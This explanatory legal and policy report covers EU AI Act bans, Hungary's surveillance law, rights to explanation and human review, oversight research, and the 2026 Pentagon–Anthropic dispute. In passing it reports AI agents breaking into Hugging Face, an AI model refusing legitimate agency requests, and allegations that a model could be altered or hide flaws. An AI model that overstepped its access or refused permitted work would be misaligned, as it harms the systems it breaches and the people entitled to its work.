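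In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a complete ban, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The compromise that followed in December gave up that position, as Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU* recounts. The final text forbids the police to use live facial recognition in public except where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

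- a targeted search for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even these uses are unlawful unless the member state has passed a law that permits them. A state can allow only some of them, or none.

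Suppose the police in a state with such a law are searching for a kidnapped girl and expect her captor to bring her through the central station. They must already have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. They then ask a judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind them, to authorise the search. The judge needs objective evidence or clear indications that scanning is necessary and proportionate, and must limit it to a particular place, period and set of people. The police may use the cameras to look for the girl, but not to identify other passers-by.

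Now suppose the tip arrives at 11 p.m. on Saturday and the train leaves in 20 minutes. The police may start scanning immediately, because they cannot realistically obtain a decision in time. They must apply to the judge without undue delay, by 11 p.m. on Sunday at the latest, and explain why they did not apply earlier. They may also register the system later, but they must complete the rights assessment before scanning.

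If the judge refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the data, including any matches. According to the recitals, they may keep material they lawfully obtained on another basis, which presumably includes the station's ordinary security footage. The police also cannot make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on a match alone.

The ban stays in force throughout. The judge applies the same test on Sunday as on any other day, and the police cannot use the kidnapping to justify scanning a protest across town. If a government suspended the ban instead, the police would not have to meet that test for any purpose until the suspension ended.

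The urgent route gives the police 24 hours to apply for authorisation, but Article 5 sets no deadline for the judge to decide. If a court took a week, the police could scan for a week without authorisation, unless national law set a shorter limit. Deletion also cannot undo an arrest. The international lawyer Douwe Korff found another loophole, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. Developers may test identification systems in real-world conditions under official supervision without a rights assessment or registration, and he feared that the police could turn to such a system in an emergency.

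Enforcement is so far the larger worry. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. In some countries, several regulators split responsibility for enforcing Article 5.

### What falls outside the bans

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. DLA Piper (2025) confirms that this exclusion applies to the Article 5 bans too. An intelligence service, or a private contractor working for it, could therefore run a social scoring system without breaching the Act.

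The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its owner. The Act does not apply when an intelligence service uses facial recognition to find foreign spies. It applies in full if the service lends the same system to the police to identify demonstrators, because under the recitals the Act covers even a military system when it is used for law enforcement.

A government could try to avoid this by calling the demonstration a threat to national security. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Privacy International* (2020) that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But that case concerned duties placed on telecommunications companies. An agency that scanned crowds with its own cameras would have a better claim to be outside EU law.

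The European Convention on Human Rights would still apply. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found violations of the rights to free expression and private life after Moscow police used facial recognition to identify a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the underground. This protection is weaker than a ban in that a state can derogate from both rights in a public emergency.

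The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, has similar gaps. It applies to public authorities but not to national defence, and a state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty also lists no forbidden practices. Each state must assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, and can conclude that none do.

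Article 46 of the AI Act allows a "derogation" from a procedure, not from a human right. Before a high-risk system goes into use, someone normally has to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality and accuracy. Under RGPD's *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a regulator may allow a specific system into use before the check is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The permission lasts for a limited period while the check continues.

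During a flood, for example, a regulator could let rescuers use an unfinished system for sorting emergency calls. In an urgent case, the rescuers could request permission during or after use, but they would have to stop if the regulator refused. Article 46 would not let a city use social scoring to decide whom to rescue first, because it relaxes the checks on permitted systems and does not affect the bans. It also has little effect at present, since the 2026 omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for systems like the one for sorting calls to December 2027.

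### Hungary tests the ban

Nicholls and Stockwell (2025) report in *‘We will fight’* that Hungary's parliament banned Pride events in March 2025 and let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) notes that the country had been under successive states of emergency since 2020, but parliament needed no emergency powers for these measures, which it rushed through as ordinary statutes without public debate.

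The new law extended beyond Pride, allowing the police to use facial recognition for any petty offence, including jaywalking. Previously, they could use it only for petty offences that carried a possible custodial sentence, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. People fined for attending a banned march also had to pay even while they challenged the fine, as 24.hu's *A Pride-ot betiltó jogszabályok visszavonását kérik Magyar Péter kormányától* (2026) reported.

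Live identification of marchers would breach Article 5, because attending a forbidden march fits none of the permitted purposes. It is less clear whether Hungary's system counts as live, because it compares still images, such as frames from street cameras, with a government database. A European Commission spokesperson said that the system's legality would depend on whether the police used it in real time or afterwards, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

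The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argues that the system effectively operates in real time. The AI Act counts identification after a short delay as real-time, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, and the Hungarian police have a direct connection to the database that could identify people while they are still marching. The argument is convincing if the police use the connection that way, but much weaker if they collect footage and run the comparisons a week later.

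According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the AI Act requires judicial authorisation and a link to a criminal offence for later identification. But these requirements are part of the high-risk rules, which have been postponed until December 2027. Until then, police can avoid a near-total ban by waiting long enough before they identify people, and the AI Act then places almost no restriction on them, though data-protection law still applies. The prospect of a fine by post gives a marcher much the same reason to stay at home as the prospect of being stopped by an officer in the street.

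The law did less to prevent marches than its drafters wanted. The police banned a march on 26 May 2025, and Hungary's supreme court overturned the decision five days later, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, then declared the June Pride march a municipal event to avoid the assembly law. Qubit's *A Tisza-kormány feladata lenne az arcfelismerő rendszerekről szóló törvény eltörlése* (2026) reported that it became the largest Pride the country had seen and that the police opened no proceedings against participants. Prosecutors charged Karácsony in January 2026, but Népszava's *Ez egy igazi Budapest Pride* reports that they later dropped the case.

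The AI Act played no visible part in this. heise online's *Pride parades* reports that the Commission had said early on that it would not hesitate to act. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), campaigners asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings. No ruling has settled whether the camera law breaches Article 5.

An election and a different court case brought change. Viktor Orbán lost power in April 2026, and nine days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the 2021 restrictions on LGBT content that underpinned the Pride ban (Reuters, *EU court says Hungary’s anti-LGBTQ rules breach law*, 2026). The police allowed the 2026 marches. On 13 October parliament voted 139 to 51 to repeal the content restrictions (Boursorama, *En Hongrie, la majorité pro-UE commence à supprimer les lois anti-LGBT+ d'Orban*).

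That repeal left the assembly law in place, which Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) had criticised when the government introduced the bill. The facial recognition law was also still in force in September. Qubit reported that Máté Szabó of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told a citizens' forum organised by his group that the cameras had already made people aware they could be identified later if they took part. The record turnout suggests that many people in Budapest took part despite that risk, but it cannot show how many stayed away.

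### Limits on government use in the United States

The United States has no federal statute that lists forbidden government uses of AI as Article 5 of the EU AI Act does. The Fourth Amendment restricts unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records. The Court has not decided whether scanning faces on a public street counts as a search. White House guidance of April 2025 requires agencies to test and monitor high-impact systems, but agencies can waive those requirements and a president can rewrite the guidance. Some cities have adopted bans, including San Francisco, which barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 but loosened it two years later so that the police could use the technology to investigate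 violent crime.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the legal research institute LawAI, proposes a different limit, under which Congress would approve the most dangerous government AI systems one by one. The paper notes that presidents depend on people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an illegal order, and they worry about prosecution and their reputations. An AI system could do a whole department's work and obey every order. Congress cannot write rules for every design choice in such a system, but it can judge a particular system, much as the Senate judges a nominee for high office.

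Congress would first pass a law naming "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployment at home. Using AI in these fields would be illegal by default, except for narrow tools and for developing and testing prototypes. To deploy anything else, the president would send Congress a description of the system, including its safeguards, permitted users and test results. Congress could negotiate changes and would then approve the deployment through ordinary legislation, with an expiry date if it wished. Officials who wilfully ran an unapproved system would face civil and criminal penalties, as would vendors who helped them.

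LawAI gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, camera footage and financial records to find undetected crimes, probably thousands of them, and recommend prosecutions. A president could have it examine political opponents and ignore allies, and defendants would find selective prosecution very hard to prove in court. Congress could refuse such a system, or approve it only with safeguards against selective searches.

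One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows too little about AI. LawAI accepts that this concern is reasonable and proposes a new congressional office with its own technical experts, some working for each party. It also points out that early Congresses fixed the number of troops and even their rations. Gridlock would at least favour caution, since a system would stay unlawful until Congress acted. But the scheme would be hard to enact, because the president would have to sign the original law or Congress would have to override a veto.

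The proposal is also poorly suited to emergencies, because ordinary legislation would usually be too slow if an agency needed an unapproved system to trace an attack in progress. Congress could approve some systems in advance for use in crises, or follow the European method and let an agency start using a system immediately, provided it applied to a court for approval within 24 hours.

### Should the security exceptions be wider?

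Supporters of wider exceptions can argue that legislators cannot foresee every danger. Suppose the police learn that foreign agents are photographing power stations. No attack is imminent, and the only offence the police can prove carries a maximum sentence of two years. Article 5 would probably forbid the police to use live facial recognition to find the agents. Seeking authorisation also means more people learn of a secret operation. The AI Act's recitals defend the national security exclusion on similar grounds, citing operational needs and the member states' sole responsibility for their own security.

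Article 5 already addresses much of this argument. The police can act against a foreseeable terrorist attack, or against a disruption of vital infrastructure that would put lives at risk, and they can start before a judge has ruled. The notices they must send to regulators omit sensitive operational details. A wider exception would mainly allow them to scan for people who pose no imminent danger and are not suspected of a serious crime, which is where abuse is most likely. Hungary first authorised facial recognition in 2016 against terrorists and international criminals, and nine years later it could be used against jaywalkers. More surveillance may not make people safer either. The criminologist Pete Fussey, who accepts that the police may use such systems to protect the public, told the forum at which Szabó spoke that crime does not necessarily change with the size of a state's surveillance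 apparatus.

For the agents at the power stations, the EU could add the offence to the permitted list and raise its maximum sentence to the required level through national law. A judge would still have to authorise each search. Intelligence work too secret for an ordinary court needs a different check. A legislature could let a security-cleared court decide whether an operation really serves national security, and apply the ordinary bans if it does not. The AI Act leaves each member state to decide whether to do this.

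## What do rights to human review and to a court give an affected person?

Most AI systems that public authorities and companies use are legal, and some help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a disability payment. The people affected have rights separate from those of the company that built the system. They can ask what the system did with their data, ask a person to reconsider the result, and go to court.

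### The European rule against purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody has complained. The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA.

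The prohibition has three exceptions. A company or authority may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. Even then, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. Tighter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

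The weak point is the word "solely", a long-standing concern according to *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. A bank could have a computer score every applicant and a clerk press "refuse" for the low scores, then claim that a human had decided.

The Court closed part of this gap in *SCHUFA*. A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked the agency to show her the data behind her score and erase what was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not explain it, because it does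 not know how the agency calculated it.

How far this reaches depends on the facts of each case. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. An applicant to a bank that rejects only half of its low scorers would have a weaker claim. Judges can also look at what the human did. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the role of Uber's staff was little more than symbolic when the company deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud.

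In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban. By March 2026, the member states' draft appeared to have dropped the changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital-rights network EDRi.

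### What counts as an explanation

A person cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but companies and their customers disagreed for years about what the phrase meant.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of the argument. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found her credit insufficient. The company that ran the check, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it supplied even suggested that her credit was good.

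The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years rather than six months. A formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

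Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press summary of its ruling, explains that a company wanting to withhold information must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule just because a trade secret is involved.

The customer eventually won on the law. An Austrian court had ruled in October 2019 that she was entitled to the information, but Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and the EU judgment came more than five years after it. A right that takes this long to enforce does little for someone who has lost the money for next month's rent.

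### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. A person seriously affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but is not entitled to a new decision. The listed systems include those that authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies when a human made the final decision with the system's help.

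Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that the Act has been infringed can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks AI systems on the market. Complainants need not be personally affected, but they have no right to a particular outcome.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Union left both articles unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, so they have applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules that define and govern the listed high-risk systems start only on 2 December 2027, as the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. An authority could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before then, so Article 86 cannot yet be used. However, Article 86 refers directly to the list, so it could also be read as already usable.

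The amended Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office with an old system might therefore refuse to give an explanation under Article 86 for almost four more years. Until then, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

### Britain, the Council of Europe and the United States

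Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, drop the general prohibition. An organisation may now automate significant decisions on most ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but restrictions remain tight for sensitive data. It must still tell people about such decisions, let them respond, have a human intervene if they ask, and let them contest the result.

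The British change matters most for people who never complain, because much of the protection now begins only when the affected person objects. Under the EU rule, an organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it automates a decision. The Act does improve on the old wording by stating that a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Ministers can define that phrase further by regulation, which could make the test stricter or looser.

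The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires states to provide accessible and effective remedies when AI systems violate human rights. People must be able to complain to a competent authority and receive enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially influenced. The treaty does not expressly guarantee human review, and each state chooses its own procedures.

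In the United States, the Constitution's guarantee of due process binds governments but not private lenders or employers. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. The state must give them notice with reasons, and an impartial official must decide on the evidence presented. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost.

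Neither case concerned algorithms, but the same test applies to them. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the programme violated due process, partly because the formula was unreliable. A hearing protects people better if they can challenge the method as well as the figures put into it.

### A benefit stopped by an algorithm

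Suppose Maria lives in an EU country and receives €600 a month in housing benefit. A computer system compares her file with utility records, infers that a partner has moved in, and stops the payments without any official looking at the case. A national law authorises the system.

She first needs proper notice. The GDPR requires the office to tell her that it uses automated decision-making, and national administrative law normally requires a written decision with reasons and instructions for how to appeal. The date on the letter matters because she often has only about a month to appeal.

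Maria can then demand a copy of her data and an explanation. The office normally has one month to respond and can take two more months if the request is complex. It might tell her that the system found a second surname on her electricity contract, treated it as a partner's, and would have continued her payments without it. She recognises the surname as the previous tenant's. If the explanation would arrive after the appeal deadline, she should appeal first and add her reasons later.

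She can also demand that a human official reconsider the decision. The official must consider the tenancy agreement and the letter from the previous tenant that she sends, and must be able to restore the payments. Merely running the same data through the system again does not count as a human review.

If the official refuses, she can ask an administrative court to set the decision aside. National law determines whether the payments continue in the meantime, but she can usually ask for an interim order if she is about to lose her home. The court can examine whether a partner lives with her, as well as whether the office followed its procedure.

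If the office refuses to explain the decision, she can separately complain to the data-protection regulator. If the regulator rejects her complaint, she is entitled under SCHUFA to have a court fully review that rejection. But the regulator generally can't restore a housing benefit, so she should not let the appeal lapse while it investigates. She may also claim compensation if a GDPR breach caused her damage, such as a fee for late rent.

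In the United States, *Goldberg* would probably entitle Maria to a hearing before her payments stopped if they were welfare she needed to live on. This would help her more than a faster explanation afterwards, because the hearing would expose the mistake while she could still pay the rent.

### Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

A right to human review depends on reviewers noticing when a machine is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the staff who operate the systems.

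Experiments support much of his first claim. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

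*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a larger experiment closer to Article 22. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants prioritized their employer's interests over fairness.

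Other studies found more resistance to bad advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. The civil servants may have been unusually careful because they took part shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud.

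The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused staff to see some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong. The staff could see and act on other information about the families. The study was not a randomised experiment, but the staff were making real decisions about children, unlike the participants in most laboratory studies.

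Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together improved results when the people were better at the task than the AI, and worsened them when the AI was better. A human reviewer is therefore most useful on matters the system handles badly, such as unusual living arrangements or missing records.

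A simple calculation shows how review can correct injustices and still make decisions less accurate overall. Suppose a system stops 1,000 benefits, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers restore 50 of those 100, but they also mistakenly restore 54 of the 900 that the system was right to stop:

(100 − 50) + 54 = 104 errors, compared with 100 before the review.

The review would still be worth having if wrongly cutting off a family does more harm than wrongly paying one. Most of these experiments measure average accuracy, which counts both mistakes equally.

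The experiments also differ from Maria's case. Their participants mostly saw the machine's advice before making their own decision, while Maria asks for a review afterwards and brings evidence that the system never had. A reviewer who has her tenancy agreement has a much easier task than one looking for an unspecified fault in a score. The findings are strong evidence against using human oversight as a routine check on every decision, but weaker evidence against a right to contest one.

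### What makes a review real

The reviewer needs the authority to reverse the decision and must be able to use it without being punished. If a manager questions every reversal but never an approval, reviewers will soon learn to approve. European data-protection regulators have long advised that whoever oversees a decision under Article 22 should have the power and competence to change it.

Reviewers also need time. An official who must clear 120 cases in an eight-hour day has four minutes for each, barely enough to read the file. An authority could reduce the workload by reviewing only contested decisions, but people who do not understand the letter or are too ill to reply would get no review.

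The Allegheny staff show why reviewers need information. A reviewer who sees only the system's score can do little except agree with it or guess. The official reviewing Maria's case needs the original records, the reason the system gave weight to the second surname, and Maria's own evidence. It may also help if the official forms a view of the case before seeing the system's answer, though this takes longer.

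Reviewers are hardest to keep independent when they work for the organisation that made the mistake. In Britain, disability-benefit claimants must ask the welfare department to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. In recent years, tribunals have still overturned roughly two-thirds of the decisions on the main disability benefit that reached a hearing. People made most of those decisions, and the figure is not an overall error rate, because claimants with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But it suggests that an outside body that hears the person directly finds mistakes that an internal review missed.

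Green would place the main check before an agency starts using an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. This would help people who never appeal, but individual review would still be needed because even a well-tested system will sometimes mistake a previous tenant for a partner.

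### Which of these rights survive an emergency?

Governments can restrict the rights to an explanation and to human review more easily than the right to a court. Article 23 of the GDPR lets a state limit the first two by legislation for purposes such as public security, if the limit is necessary and proportionate and respects the essence of fundamental rights. The state doesn't have to derogate from a human-rights treaty to do this.

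In May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, a Hungarian government decree suspended action on people's requests under Articles 15 to 22 of the GDPR about data connected with the virus, until the state of danger ended. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, responded that an emergency alone does not justify restricting these rights and that a suspension with no fixed end would in effect be unlawful.

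A government could reasonably delay some reviews in a crisis. If an epidemic halves an office's staff, the office might take three months to answer a request that normally takes one. The government would find it much harder to justify refusing review altogether to people whose benefits it had stopped, since it could continue their payments until someone had time to review the decision.

Access to a court has stronger protection than human review, since even a state that derogates from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must still give people an effective remedy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no derogation clause of its own, and the CJEU held in *Schrems* (2015) that a law that leaves people without any legal remedy violates the essence of the right to judicial protection.

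If Hungary's decree had also closed the courts, nobody could have obtained a ruling on whether the decree was lawful. When courts stay open, a person who loses the right to an explanation can still ask a judge to decide whether the emergency justified that loss. Judges may hear cases by video, extend deadlines or postpone less urgent matters and still review emergency measures.

### Why individual rights do little against a catastrophe

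Even a successful appeal may leave the system unchanged. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when they were unemployed and properly claiming benefits. In 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled repeatedly that such averages did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it continued the practice until November 2019. In all, it claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people.

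A court with power over the whole Robodebt scheme could have helped those people sooner, and group actions eventually forced a settlement. But each Robodebt decision was addressed to a named person. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody received a decision they could ask a human to reconsider. Someone harmed by a pathogen that a model helped design could sue afterwards, but an explanation of the model's logic would come too late to protect them.

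Article 85 of the AI Act comes closest to filling this gap, because a complaint can concern the system rather than a decision about the complainant. The complaint still depends on an authority that has the power, evidence and will to act. Perez notes that research on human oversight studies people's roles in automated decisions but does not treat stopping a system as a question of legal design. He had two language models independently classify about 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents.

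## What happened in 2026 when governments acted without a dedicated law?

The United States had no statute for halting a frontier model in 2026, but its government still tried to control what frontier developers did. In February the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, and the administration asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. In July Hugging Face's defences stopped the attack by OpenAI's agents without any government order.

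### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms of use for the military always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind.

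According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

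The Defense Production Act dates from 1950 and lets the president make companies accept defence orders and fill them before other work. In 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering powers to order developers to report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Hegseth's threat went much further, and the Act probably would not have supported it. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were such terms. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so no court has ruled on the point. The Act would be even less useful for halting a model, because Congress wrote it to get things made.

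At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies with no military role, including the federal housing-finance regulator, stopped using Claude. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

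The government's action rested on two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of the military code, enacted in 2010, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is similar but covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Neither lets the government switch off a model that other people use. Section 3252 also requires the Secretary to consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the risk to Congress.

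Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that new versions might contain hidden flaws. He also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations and had become hostile in the press. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a forbidden use. If that account is right, the Pentagon had a reasonable objection, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to answer the phone. But the objection was to a contract term, and the Pentagon could have resolved it by buying from another supplier.

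### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it had to challenge the FASCSA designation directly in a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the section 3252 designation and the wider bans that month. The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reported.

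Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. Undisputed evidence from Anthropic showed that it cannot see, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could sabotage a model in use. They also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on other companies dealing with Anthropic. Lin also cited as evidence against the government an email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

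Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given the company no notice or chance to respond, although nothing was urgent. A few days' notice would have let Anthropic correct the mistake about how its technology worked. She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

On 25 September 2026, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the FASCSA designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges therefore did not need to find that Anthropic could access a running system.

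| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Procedural steps the Pentagon skipped | A serious error | A harmless error |
| Notice before the designation | Necessary, because nothing was urgent | Unnecessary, because Anthropic heard promptly and could contest it afterwards |
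| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation stands |

The statutes explain much of the difference. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that FASCSA does not require one. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had already told the court that the two designations were separate actions under different laws.

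But the judges also read the evidence differently. The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. This was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model had refused some requests in 2025. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing suggested the agency was dissatisfied. The appeals court also pointed to a dispute over whether the contract allowed a particular overseas operation. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

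The disagreement over skipped procedure matters more for anyone drafting an AI law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon failed to follow steps that FASCSA requires before an exclusion, and that the majority excused this. If courts treat such steps as optional whenever they think the decision was reasonable, officials have little reason to follow them.

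Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant FASCSA for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), the ruling could let the government use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants.

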